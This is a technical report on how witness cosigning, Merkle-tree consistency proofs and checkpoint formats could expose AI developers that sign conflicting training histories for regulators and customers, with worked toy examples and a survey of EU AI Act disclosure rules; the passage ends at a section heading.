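# Witness Cosigning and Quorum Certificates for Detecting Conflicting AI Training Histories

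## Training histories and the tools that commit to them

Witness cosigning is a way to stop whoever keeps a record from giving different people different versions of it. The record keeper issues short signed statements about the record. Several outside witnesses compare each new statement with the ones they signed before, then add their own signatures. A statement with enough of these signatures is a quorum certificate. Engineers developed the method for public logs, such as those that list the certificates behind secure websites. Here the record is the history of how a company trained an AI model. As of December 2026 nobody appears to run a witness network for such histories, so this report infers how the method would apply to training from tools that work elsewhere.

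### What a training run produces

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. A program takes a small batch of data, measures how badly the current weights predict it, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. A large run repeats this step many times.

The run consumes the batches in a particular order. It depends on code and on settings such as the size of each weight update and the random seed. It also carries an optimizer state, the data used to work out each update. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a saved state that includes them takes roughly three times the space of the weights alone. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights. They usually call it a checkpoint, but people who build logs use that word for a signed statement, so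 "weight snapshot" is less ambiguous. An engineer can resume the run where it stopped with a snapshot, the optimizer state, the code, the settings and the remaining batches, but the next steps come out differently if only the weights are restored.

Most models go through several such phases. A sample answer in the *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, describes a typical case, with one pass over a large body of text to learn next-word prediction, then ten passes over a set of human preferences. Each phase has its own data, and a developer can omit any phase from the training history it reports.

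A training record is an ordered, append-only list of entries in which the developer describes all this. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say it should include the source, collection method and license of each part of the data, the filtering steps, the resulting dataset versions, and enough of the configuration to reproduce the run. It should also include human decisions, such as who approved the run and who waived a rule for a doubtful source. An entry can hold a short fingerprint in place of the thing it describes, such as a list of a trillion words in training order.

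Outsiders care about this history because they can learn so little of it from the finished weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that nobody can read billions of parameters the way a programmer reads source code, and that repeating a run with identical code and data can still give different weights. Retraining a large model to check it would also cost far too much. So a buyer who wants to know whether a developer trained the model on the tests it later passed, a publisher looking for its books, and a government worried about biological sequence data all have to rely on the developer's account. Sabotage is another reason to want a history. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

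### Who receives an account, and what the law requires

Regulators, customers, auditors and the public receive different amounts of information about how a model was trained. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, considers item by item what a company might publish and what it might show only to trusted parties such as its home government. Belfield also notes that the length of a run, its computing power, the size of its dataset and the expected capability of the model should be in rough proportion, so a government that has all four figures can ask questions when they do not fit. This check does not detect a company that gives two readers different sets of figures, each consistent on its own.

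The EU's AI Act writes this division into law. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the training process, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must give different documentation to downstream companies that build the model into their own products, and according to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, this includes the type and provenance of the training data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

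The *Model Documentation Form* marks who should see each item, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) does the equivalent job for the public. Put together they look like this:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
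| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, e.g. crawlers and collection dates |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No | One of three broad ranges |
| Computing power for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |

The accounts therefore differ even when the developer is honest. For instance, the public summary names a third party's private dataset only if its use is already publicly known; otherwise a general description is enough. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template properly, but it does not check whether particular works were used in training.

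Article 53 does not require the accounts to agree. The nearest provision is *Article 101*, which lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This punishes a false answer to the Commission, but only after someone discovers that it is false. Signatories to the code of practice promise to keep old versions of their documentation for ten years and to protect the records from "unintended alterations", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Transparency Chapter*. But the developer holds those records, and a second version that it writes on purpose is not an unintended alteration.

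Comparing the documents directly is also hard. The Act puts the AI Office under a duty of confidentiality, so it cannot simply show a customer what the developer filed. Customers can complain to the AI Office, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, but a customer with a plausible package has no reason to. Enforcement is also new. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026 (the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the 29th according to Mondaq), and more than 30 of the recipients had not yet published a training summary.

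California's AB 2013 is simpler and requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary need not list individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Popular AI's description mentions no link between the summary and what the developer tells a regulator or a customer in private. xAI is challenging the law, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A trial court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed skeptical of the challenge. The court had not ruled by November 28.

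So the law produces several partial accounts, and their readers mostly cannot show each other their copies. They could still compare a short value that represents the whole underlying record without revealing any of it, using cryptographic tools that have existed for decades.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives an unrelated one. For a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Everything that follows depends on this property, called collision resistance. It means that publishing a document's hash commits the publisher to that document. They can keep the document private for now, but they can't later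 produce a different one with the same hash.

No one can feasibly recover a file from its hash. But if an entry is short and predictable, an outsider who suspects that it names a certain dataset can hash that guess and compare the hashes. The usual remedy is to mix a long random number into the entry before hashing it.

A signer creates a digital signature on a message with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so the signer can't plausibly deny it later. The check doesn't show whether the message is true.

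Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, use its signing feature. They propose that publishers sign finished models and record each signature in a public log, so that users can check that they downloaded the same version as everyone else. They also suggest that trainers commit to their datasets in a way that lets them prove later whether a given item was in the set.

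A hash chain is the simplest way to commit to a growing list. The first value is the hash of the first entry, and each later value is the hash of the previous value together with the new entry. The latest value depends on every entry so far and on their order, so nobody can alter entry three without changing every value after it. The drawback is that checking a long chain takes a lot of work. A reader who has the value for entry 500,000 and wants to know whether the value for entry 1,000,000 extends it has to go through the half-million steps in between.

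### Merkle trees, worked by hand

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces this work. The algorithm hashes each entry separately, then hashes neighboring hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root hash, is left. The root hash changes if any entry changes. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total and the right branch takes the rest, so six entries split into four and two.

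Real hashes are too long to work through on paper, so this example uses a toy function that combines two numbers *x* and *y* by taking the remainder of 3*x* + 5*y* after division by 97. A training record starts with four entries: (1) the code and settings, (2) the first dataset, (3) the second dataset, and (4) the first weight snapshot. The developer then adds (5) a fingerprint of the later batches and (6) the final snapshot. The six entries hash to 12, 45, 80, 7, 33 and 61.

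| Covers entries | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3×12 + 5×45 = 261 | 67 |
| 3–4 | 3×80 + 5×7 = 275 | 81 |
| 1–4 (old root) | 3×67 + 5×81 = 606 | 24 |
| 5–6 | 3×33 + 5×61 = 404 | 16 |
| 1–6 (new root) | 3×24 + 5×16 = 152 | 55 |

A reader who checked the record when it had four entries kept only its root, 24. The developer now gives this reader the new root, 55, and wants to show that the first four entries haven't changed. The consistency proof is a single number, 16, which is the hash that covers entries five and six. The reader computes 3×24 + 5×16 = 152, takes the remainder, and gets 55, which matches the new root. The reader now knows that the old record sits unchanged at the start of the new one, without having seen any of the six entries.

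Four is a convenient size because the old tree is a complete subtree of the new one. If the reader had stopped at three entries, the old root would have been 3×67 + 5×80 = 601, which is 19 modulo 97, and the proof would need the four hashes 67, 80, 7 and 16. The reader would rebuild the old root, 19, from the first two hashes and the new root, 55, from all four.

An inclusion proof shows whether a particular entry is in the record. To show that the second dataset is entry three of six, the developer provides the entry and the hashes 7, 67 and 16. The reader hashes the entry to get 80, combines it with 7 to get 81, combines 67 with that to get 24, and combines that with 16 to get 55. If the result matches the root, the entry is in the record. A developer could use such proofs to give a customer a partial account and still tie it to the full record. For a million entries, an inclusion proof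 takes at most 20 hashes and a consistency proof at most 21, so each is under 700 bytes with SHA-256.

Now suppose the developer quietly rewrites entry three, so that its hash is 81 instead of 80. The hash for entries three and four becomes 84, the root over the first four becomes 39, and the root over all six becomes 3. The reader still holds 24, which combined with the honest 16 gives 55, not 3, so the check fails. With the toy function, the developer can still pass the check by sending 25 in place of 16, since 3×24 + 5×25 = 197, which leaves 3. Finding 25 takes a minute of arithmetic. With a real hash function, the same trick would require a collision, which the function is designed to prevent. Real trees also hash entries and pairs slightly differently, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.

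### Two records, seven witnesses

None of this helps if the two readers never held the same root. Suppose a developer's second dataset includes books that publishers say the developer had no right to use. A regulator is asking about copyright, and a buyer wants a model that knows a lot of literature. The developer writes two training records of six entries each, identical except for the third, which describes the second dataset. The regulator's copy leaves out the disputed books, and the buyer's copy includes them.

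In the toy example, the regulator's third entry hashes to 80, which gives a root of 55, and the buyer's hashes to 81, which gives a root of 3. The developer signs a checkpoint statement for each version of the record, a short message that commits to the whole record up to its latest entry, and sends each reader the matching one. Every signature is valid, and every inclusion proof works against the root its reader holds. If the developer keeps extending both versions, each will pass its consistency proofs for years. The developer has equivocated, meaning it has made conflicting signed statements about the same record to different parties, and neither reader can detect this from their own copy.

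Seven outside organizations, called witnesses, also sign checkpoint statements. A trust policy lists the witnesses a reader accepts and sets how many of them must have signed. The regulator and the buyer have the same policy, which requires signatures from any five of these seven, so the developer's signature alone no longer satisfies either of them. To get both conflicting histories accepted, the developer needs five witness signatures on the statement with root 55 and five on the statement with root 3, all from the same seven organizations.

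## Equivocation and the things it resembles

A witness that has signed the statement with root 55 should refuse the one with root 3 only if the two contradict each other. Honest developers can also produce differing statements, because they keep several training records at once and extend and correct them. Witnesses and readers therefore need a test that distinguishes contradictions from these ordinary differences.

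### The definition

A producer equivocates when it signs two checkpoint statements about the same record and no single append-only history fits both. The statement (*r*, *n*, *h*) means that record *r* had the root hash *h* when it had *n* entries. Two statements (*r*, *n*, *h*) and (*r*, *m*, *g*), with *n* no larger than *m*, fit together if some list of *m* entries has the root *g* and its first *n* entries have the root *h*. Otherwise they conflict. When *m* is larger than *n*, some list probably satisfies any pair of roots, but finding one for roots from incompatible histories would mean breaking the hash function, so for practical purposes it doesn't exist.

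Equivocation doesn't depend on who received the statements, and one reader could hold both. It doesn't depend on motive either, since a developer that restores its logging server from an old backup and keeps signing can equivocate by accident. The statements must be signed, though. A developer that tells a regulator one thing in a meeting and a customer another in a sales deck has misled somebody, but neither of them has conflicting signed statements to prove it. The EU's documents for different audiences don't conflict merely because one has less detail than another.

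Other definitions vary a little. *SCITT Architecture* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, defines equivocation as a state in which a log service *could* give different views of its log about the same item, though an honest operator may never do so. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes the act itself, in which a server shows one message to Alice and a different one to Bob. It presents a system in which either all users get the same message or at least one honest user can produce publicly verifiable evidence of misbehavior, such as two different hashes that the server signed for the same time period. For training records, the signed pair is the most useful thing to define, since a regulator can act on it.

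### Rewriting, omission, falsehood and second records

| What the developer does | Has it signed conflicting statements? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the regulator and the buyer different versions of one record | Yes | Nobody, until the two compare statements |
| Rewrites an entry it has already signed for, then signs the new version for everyone | Yes | Any reader that kept the old root |
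| Leaves a dataset out of the record from the start | No | Someone with outside knowledge of the data |
| Writes a false entry and shows it to everyone | No | Someone with outside knowledge of the training |
| Keeps a second record under another name | No | Someone who learns that both names refer to one run |

Rewriting a history also meets the definition of equivocation, though people usually treat it as a separate offense. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for public logs of website certificates, specifies separate checks for auditors to confirm that a log only grows and that it gives everyone the same view. It describes the second check as harder because the parties need some way to share what they received. Both offenses leave the same evidence, two signatures that cannot belong to the same history. A single reader can hold both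 signatures after a rewrite, but when a log shows different histories to different readers, each reader has only one.

If the developer rewrites entry three before signing anything that covers it, nobody has an earlier root to compare with. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for logs that a company keeps privately and commits to in public, therefore recommends adding each entry as soon as the event happens. A producer that assembles its log at the end of the period can leave out any event, and no later check will catch the omission.

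Omissions and false entries differ from equivocation because the regulator and the buyer hold identical roots, so comparing roots shows only that both received the same record. Fasllija, in *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, lists omitted entries, altered data and inconsistent views as ways a log can misbehave, and points out that an append-only structure doesn't by itself prevent inconsistent views. Witnesses help with inconsistent views but do much less about a consistent log that omits entries.

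### Why a lone reader cannot see it

The regulator receives the same statements, signatures and proofs, byte for byte, whether the developer is honest and the version without the disputed books is the only one, or the developer has also written the buyer's version. Any test the regulator runs on those bytes therefore gives the same result in both cases. A test that raised an alarm when the buyer's version existed would also raise a false alarm about an honest developer, so the regulator cannot detect the equivocation from those bytes alone.

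Consistency proofs don't expose equivocation either. In Mih's design, each checkpoint includes the size and commitment of the previous one, so anyone can check that the history they hold has no breaks. Mih notes that a producer with two branches can pass this check on each of them. A witness can detect the conflict by comparing each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted, but a reader who opens a file once has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

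A reader can get a second view by asking under another identity. Fasllija describes a client that requests the latest signed root twice, once under its own name and once through an anonymizing service such as Tor, so that the server can't tailor the second answer. Without a check like this, or contact with other readers, a reader can't detect the split. An implementer's story on transparency.dev, a site about public logs, makes the same point, and its fictional team launches its log without solving the problem.

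### Fork consistency

File storage researchers worked out what users can still count on when they can't trust the server. In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004), Li, Krohn and colleagues described a network file system for groups that keep their files on somebody else's machine. Their main concern was open-source software. In 2003 an intruder had used a stolen password to take over the main code servers of Debian, a version of Linux, and the administrators had to freeze development for several days while they looked for damage.

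In the simplest version of SUNDR, the server keeps an ordered list of every read and change. Each user signs their operation together with the entire history before it. Before each new operation, a user's software downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that the user's last operation is still there. The server can't forge a user's signature, but it can hide operations. Suppose user A changes a file and the server hides the change from user B, who then reads the file. A has signed a history that ends with the change, while B has signed one that omits the change and ends with the read.

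Li (2006), in *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure*, gives the general rule that two histories have forked if neither is a prefix of the other. So ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨1, 3⟩ have forked, but ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨1, 2, 3⟩ have not, because the second reader has only seen more of the same history. This is the same test as the definition of equivocation, but with whole lists instead of root hashes.

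Now suppose the server tries to show A something that B writes later. B's signature covers B's whole history, so the server has to send all of it or the signature won't verify. A's software finds that A's own change is missing from that history and raises an alarm. The server can avoid this only by hiding all of B's later changes from A, and all of A's from B. This property is called fork consistency. *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* represents the possible histories as a tree whose branches never rejoin. To hide one change, the server must also hide every later one, which people are likely to notice.

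Li and colleagues call this the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online, but it still allows one attack. If user A logs in, changes a file and logs out, and user B doesn't know whether A was ever there, the server can discard A's change. To limit the damage, they suggest a "time stamp box", a machine that may write to a single file and updates it every five seconds. If two users both see its latest update, they know the server can't have separated them for longer than that. The box does much of what a witness does, because it gives all users the same outside reference to check their views against.

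Only the developer writes a training record, whereas in SUNDR every user writes and every user's signature covers the history. But a reader's saved root serves the same purpose as a SUNDR user's own last operation. A regulator that accepted a root at position 600 will accept a later statement only with a consistency proof from that root, and the developer can't produce one for any statement on the buyer's branch. The developer therefore can't move the regulator to the buyer's version unnoticed, even years later when the copyright dispute is over and a single version would be more convenient. It has to maintain both versions for as long as both readers keep asking for new statements.

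Unfortunately, the developer can easily keep the branches apart. SUNDR's users worked on the same files and would wonder why a colleague's changes never appeared, but a regulator and a corporate customer share no work and may never speak. The storage result is therefore weaker here than it sounds, because although the developer can't rejoin the branches, nothing in ordinary business forces anyone to compare them.

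One signed item can also appear on both branches. Li proved that if too many of a system's servers are dishonest, no protocol with a single round of messages per operation can deliver fork consistency. The user has to sign a request before learning the current history, so the dishonest servers can place that request in two histories. In AI training, the signed item might be an auditor's letter approving the second dataset. The developer could append the same letter to both versions of the training history, making each look more credible. If the auditor quotes the current root hash in the letter, the letter fits only one version.

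### Equal and unequal positions

If the regulator and the buyer hold signed statements about the same run at position 600 with different root hashes, the statements prove that the developer equivocated, because a list of 600 entries has exactly one root hash. Checking this requires neither the entries nor the developer's help.

If the regulator's statement is at 600 and the buyer's is at 640, the roots should differ, because the buyer's covers forty more entries. Nobody can tell by looking whether the later root extends the earlier one. For these two sizes, a consistency proof consists of six hashes:

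| Entries covered | Used to rebuild the root at 600 | Used to rebuild the root at 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–512 | Yes | Yes |
| 513–576 | Yes | Yes |
| 577–592 | Yes | Yes |
| 593–600 | Yes | Yes |
| 601–608 | No | Yes |
| 609–640 | No | Yes |

If both rebuilt roots match the signed ones, the statements are consistent. Six hashes that rebuild neither root prove nothing, because anyone could have made them up. If all six combine to the buyer's signed root at 640, but the first four do not combine to the regulator's signed root at 600, the proof shows a conflict. Unless somebody has broken the hash function, only one set of six values can produce the buyer's root, so the first 600 entries in the buyer's version can't be the regulator's 600 entries.

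The toy tree shows this on a smaller scale. The regulator has root 24 at position four and the buyer has root 3 at position six. The numbers 39 and 16 combine to 3, since 3×39 + 5×16 = 197, which leaves 3 after division by 97. In the buyer's version the first four entries therefore had the root 39, where the regulator has 24. (This assumes a hash function that nobody can cheat, which the toy is not.)

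The developer has no reason to hand over hashes that would show its two signatures conflict. The buyer can compute those hashes itself if it holds all 640 entries, or just the hash of each entry. Laurie and colleagues describe this kind of evidence, in which a signed root doesn't match the root calculated from a copy of the log. If no outsider has a copy and the developer doesn't answer, the signatures may well conflict, but nobody can show it. The developer's silence could also be due to an outage.

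A careful cheater could exploit this by never giving the two readers statements at the same position. For example, the regulator might get statements at 600 and 700, and the buyer at 640 and 740. One remedy is to fix the positions in advance, say at every hundredth entry, and have readers reject statements at any other position. Kucherenko and colleagues similarly number statements by time period, so that everyone should have the same hash for the same period.

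### Which runs count as the same run

The discussion so far assumes that the two statements are about the same record, but a system needs a way to decide when they are. In Certificate Transparency, as Laurie and colleagues specify it, the operator fixes a unique identifier and key pair for each log before the log opens. Mih identifies a log by the producer's identity together with a name for the log, and witnesses apply their checks separately to each combination. If the producer replaces its signing key, it first adds an entry under the old key that names the new one, and the log keeps its identity.

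Nobody appears to have written rules like these for training runs, so what follows is extrapolation. A training run is harder to name than a certificate log because runs branch all the time, for good reasons.

An honest developer can equivocate by restarting a run from an earlier snapshot if its record is a history of only the surviving weights. For example, the error may start climbing at entry 600, so the engineers go back to the weight snapshot from entry 500 and continue with smaller updates. The developer deletes entries 501 to 600, writes new ones, and eventually signs a second, different root at position 600. The record should instead be a history of events, in which the run keeps its identifier through a restart and entry 601 reports the return to the snapshot from entry 500. An auditor can then work out which steps the final weights descend from and see what the team abandoned.

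Honest parallel experiments can look like equivocation if the signed statements name only the company. A team may train eight versions of a model at once with different settings, and all eight records may reach position 600 with different roots. These records do not conflict as long as each statement has its own run identifier inside the signed text. A developer that has written two versions of one run can also pass them off as two experiments. The developer should assign the identifier before the first entry and never reuse it for another run. A company could also put all its experiments in one record, with a label on each entry. That would make it harder to explain away conflicting records as separate experiments, but as Mih points out, a checkpoint reveals the size of a log and how often the producer signs, so outsiders would learn roughly how busy the lab is.

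Engineers sometimes merge models, for example by averaging the weights of two finished runs. The merged model has two histories, but a list can continue only one of them, because it cannot have both runs' roots at position 600. The rule that traps a dishonest file server therefore also forbids an honest merge inside a single record. The merged model needs a third record, whose first entry should give the identifier, position and root hash of each parent. A reader who wants the full history has to follow all three records. A model that another team fine-tunes from a released one can use the same arrangement with a single parent. When a parent run ends, the developer should publish a final statement for it, as Laurie and colleagues require of a log that shuts down, so that nobody can add entries unnoticed.

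Corrections are simpler. If entry 212 gives the wrong license for a dataset, the developer appends a new entry, say entry 655, that names entry 212 and gives the right license. Editing entry 212 instead would put the developer in conflict with every reader who holds a root from position 212 or later. The run has to keep its identifier here too, otherwise a developer could escape an embarrassing record by issuing a "corrected" one under a new name. A valid inclusion proof for entry 212 shows a buyer that the entry is in the record, but not that entry 655 corrects it. The buyer has to ask for later corrections separately or read the rest of the record. If the law requires the developer to delete something, Mih's approach is to delete the underlying file and leave its hash in the log.

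Naming rules handle the last case worst. The developer registers a single run twice, as Run 17 for the regulator and Run 18 for the buyer, and describes the disputed books only in Run 18. The records don't conflict under the definition because their identifiers differ, so every witness can honestly sign both. Mih concedes that a log can't show it is the producer's only log, and leaves users who care about this to tie the log's identity to an accountable party by other means.

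Two rules would narrow the gap. First, each company must keep a single master record that lists every run identifier. If the regulator and the buyer both follow it, each sees that Run 17 and Run 18 exist and can ask about the other one. To hide either run from one of them, the company would have to equivocate in the master record. Second, each run's record must end with the hash of the released weights, and no two runs may claim the same weights. The buyer can then hash the model it received and ask the regulator whether it has the same run on file.

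A developer can get around the second rule by changing one number in the weights, which changes the hash and technically makes a different model. The buyer's question still helps, since the regulator would have no record of the buyer's hash. But a buyer that uses the model over the internet never has the weights and can't hash them. For those customers, the law would have to require the developer to quote the same run identifier in the regulator's file and the customer's documentation. An identifier is short and reveals nothing about the data, so the customer could publish it. If the developer gave the Commission a false identifier in answer to a request, that would presumably count as incorrect information, which the Commission can already punish with a fine.

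## What a checkpoint statement about training contains

A checkpoint statement about training needs a run identifier, the position, the root hash, the time and the developer's signature. Nobody appears to have published a standard format, so the example here uses one from public logs.

### The five fields

*Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from a community project named C2SP, lays out a statement as a few lines of plain text. In that format, the developer would send the regulator this at position six:

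```
lab.example/run-17
6
55

— lab.example/run-17 SpE85wAAAABqHXRAr7VbYt2KqL9eMw0cHf4DzX8uPJ3nSg6iOa1Rdk5TvE+yCh7BlN2WoU9mQx4FpZ0sIj8GtA3/Kb6VeY1HnR5fkQ==
```

The first line names the record, the second gives the number of entries, and the third is the root hash. The root hash here is 55 because it comes from the toy hash function, and a real one would take up 44 characters. The last line holds the developer's signature, which is invented here. The buyer's statement has the same first two lines, but its root hash is 3 and its signature is different.

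The three lines of text contain no date, because the time goes into the signature. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, defines a signature format for witnesses that a log can also use for itself. The signer puts a label and a time in front of the three lines and signs the result:

```
cosignature/v1
time 1780315200
lab.example/run-17
6
55
```

The long number counts the seconds since the start of 1970 and stands for noon UTC on June 1, 2026. Because the date is separate from the three lines, several parties can sign the same lines at different times, and a reader can compare two statements line by line without having to ignore differing dates.

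| Field | What the developer (or someone else) could do without it |
|---|---|
| Record identity | Pass off a statement about one run as a statement about another |
| Position | Explain away two different roots by saying that one is newer |
| Root hash | Change the entries after signing |
| Time | Present an old statement as the current one |
| Signature | Forge a statement in the developer's name, or deny having made one |

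The format also allows extra lines below the root hash, but facts such as the model's name or its computing power belong in an entry, where the root hash protects them. ML-DSA-44, the signature type C2SP recommends for new systems, doesn't cover the extra lines, so anyone could alter them and the signature would still verify.

ML-DSA-44 signatures take 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older Ed25519 type in the example, but they should resist attacks by quantum computers. That seems worth the extra space for training records, since a copyright dispute can start years after a run ends.

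The weakest field is the time, because the developer's own clock supplies it. An outside time-stamping authority can help. In one arrangement from *RFC 9921*, the signer sends the authority a hash of the finished signature and attaches the token it returns. The token shows that the statement existed by a certain time, so the developer can't backdate it. But an authority that only stamps what it receives would stamp conflicting statements for a regulator and a buyer without comparing them.

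### A draft for private logs

Anyone can read the entries in a public log, and no developer will allow that for a training record. Mih's Checkpointed Local Log, dated August 31, 2026, is a closer match because the company keeps its entries private.

Each statement contains the number of entries, a commitment to them, the time of issue and, optionally, the longest gap the company will allow before the next statement. It also links to the previous statement, so a reader can notice if one is missing. For example, a regulator that receives a statement for position 800 can see that the previous one was at position 700 and ask for it if it never arrived.

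The commitment comes from a Merkle Mountain Range, a structure that keeps several complete trees instead of joining them all under one root. In the toy example, it would hold 24 for the first four entries and 16 for the last two. Adding entries never changes a finished tree, which suits a log that keeps growing.

Mih's rules don't require a company to publish statements. If it publishes them, it must declare the longest gap between them, prove that each one extends the last, and name the independent witnesses it relies on. For entries after the latest witnessed statement, it may claim no more than it could for a log with no witnesses.

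This is an individual draft with one author. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF. This one expires on March 4, 2027, and according to its front page it should be cited only as work in progress. The draft does not mention training. Mih's examples include receipts from AI agents and lists of software components, and the log treats every entry as an opaque string. A developer could use the design for a training record but would have to work out what to put in the entries without help from the draft.

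### What the entries should hold

The entries should let an examiner repeat any part of the run and check whether the result matches the developer's description. The record can stay small because it holds only hashes. The developer keeps the large files and provides the few that an examiner requests.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), an early design of this kind, was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and logs, for every step, which data points went into the batch, a hash of those data points, and the settings. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next *k* steps with the logged batches, and checks that the result is close to the next saved set. The hashes stop a trainer from publishing a made-up log and later inventing a dataset to fit it.

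A re-run step has to match the recorded result closely but can't match it exactly, because graphics chips add small random differences at each step. Jia and colleagues measured how fast these differences add up for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001, and repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave about 0.96. Re-running everything from the beginning is therefore nearly useless as a check, so the record needs saved states along the way.

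A hash of the weights is not enough, because comparing two hashes shows whether two files are identical but not how close their weights are. The examiner has to receive the weights from the end of the stretch, confirm that they match the hash in the record, and then measure the distance.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete list of what to save for a stretch of training, called a segment. At the start of the segment, the trainer records the weights, the optimizer state and the state of the random data augmentation, such as flipping or cropping images. The trainer also records which batches the segment used and the weights at its end.

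The following entries would probably be enough for a whole run. This suggested list combines these designs with the rules on restarts and identifiers from the previous section.

| Entry | What it holds | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Run identifier, settings, hashes of the code and the starting weights | Repeat the run's first steps |
| Dataset | Root hash over its documents, source, license | Check that a batch came from the declared data |
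| Segment | Hashes of the starting state and the final weights, list of batches | Re-run this stretch |
| Event | Restart, changed setting or correction | Follow the run through interruptions |
| Closing | Hash of the released weights | Match the record to a model |

The statement needs an entry for the starting weights because a developer could take somebody else's model, train it a little more, and claim to have trained it from scratch. Jia and colleagues ask for either a separate proof for the earlier model or a statistical test of whether the starting weights look random. For ResNet-20, the test needed an average of only seven training steps to detect that the weights were no longer freshly initialized, when the model was barely better than guessing.

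Nguyen and colleagues point out that their design doesn't force the segments to belong to one run, so a trainer could record segments from one run and hand over the model from another. Closing this gap adds almost no overhead. The hash at the end of each segment has to equal the hash at the start of the next, and the hash at the end of the last segment has to equal the hash of the released model.

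### What it costs

The storage a developer needs depends mostly on how often it saves the weights. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 epochs (passes over the data) of 390 steps each. Saving at every step would produce 78,000 copies of the model, while saving once per epoch would produce 200. Engineers often save once per epoch anyway, and the error at that interval was still well below that of two unrelated models, so in this case the log needed almost no extra storage.

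*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they never see. The verifier runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An enclave can't hold a whole large language model, so the cloud company commits to blocks, each covering a few layers for a few training steps. This requires saving the weights, the optimizer state and all the intermediate values that pass between blocks.

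Hashing this much data one piece at a time would delay training. AFTUNE therefore splits each array into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the GPU, and hashes the list of results into one value. Even so, hashing usually accounted for most of the slowdown, because training has to wait for it.

In SciCheck, the trainer builds a Merkle tree over each epoch's saved states at the end of the epoch and publishes only the root. The verifier then picks the segments to check, and the trainer deletes the rest to reduce storage.

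| Design | Models tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Image classifiers | No extra storage at one save per epoch, 390 times as many copies at one per step |
| Jin and colleagues | Up to 14 billion weights in the main tests | For the largest model, 11–28% more training time and 179–304 GB per 2,048 training examples |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Up to about 500,000 weights | 5–17 times less storage than keeping every saved state; checking costs 1.5–2.3 times as much as retraining |

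AFTUNE's storage figure is the most worrying one for scaling up. The largest model processed 2,048 examples in about two minutes, so a full day of training would require storing roughly 120 terabytes at the lower storage figure. Deleting most of that data after each draw, as SciCheck does, looks close to essential. SciCheck's high checking overhead comes mostly from a reference run that the verifier trains for comparison. Re-running ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, though on tiny models.

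The developer must also fix the exact hashing method, or the same files will give different hashes. In AFTUNE, the result depends on the chunk size. The root also depends on the shape of the tree. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a training ledger that repeats the last hash whenever a row of the tree has an odd number of hashes. Under that rule, the regulator's six toy entries have the root 33 instead of 55. An honest developer with two logging tools could therefore sign two different roots for the same record and appear to be cheating. The opening entry should specify the chunk size, the order of the weights and the rule for building the tree.

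Xu and colleagues' ledger builds its dataset root from the documents' identifiers. If these are plain serial numbers, the developer can replace a document's text without changing the root. The tree should cover hashes of the text.

### Why the draw has to come after the commitment

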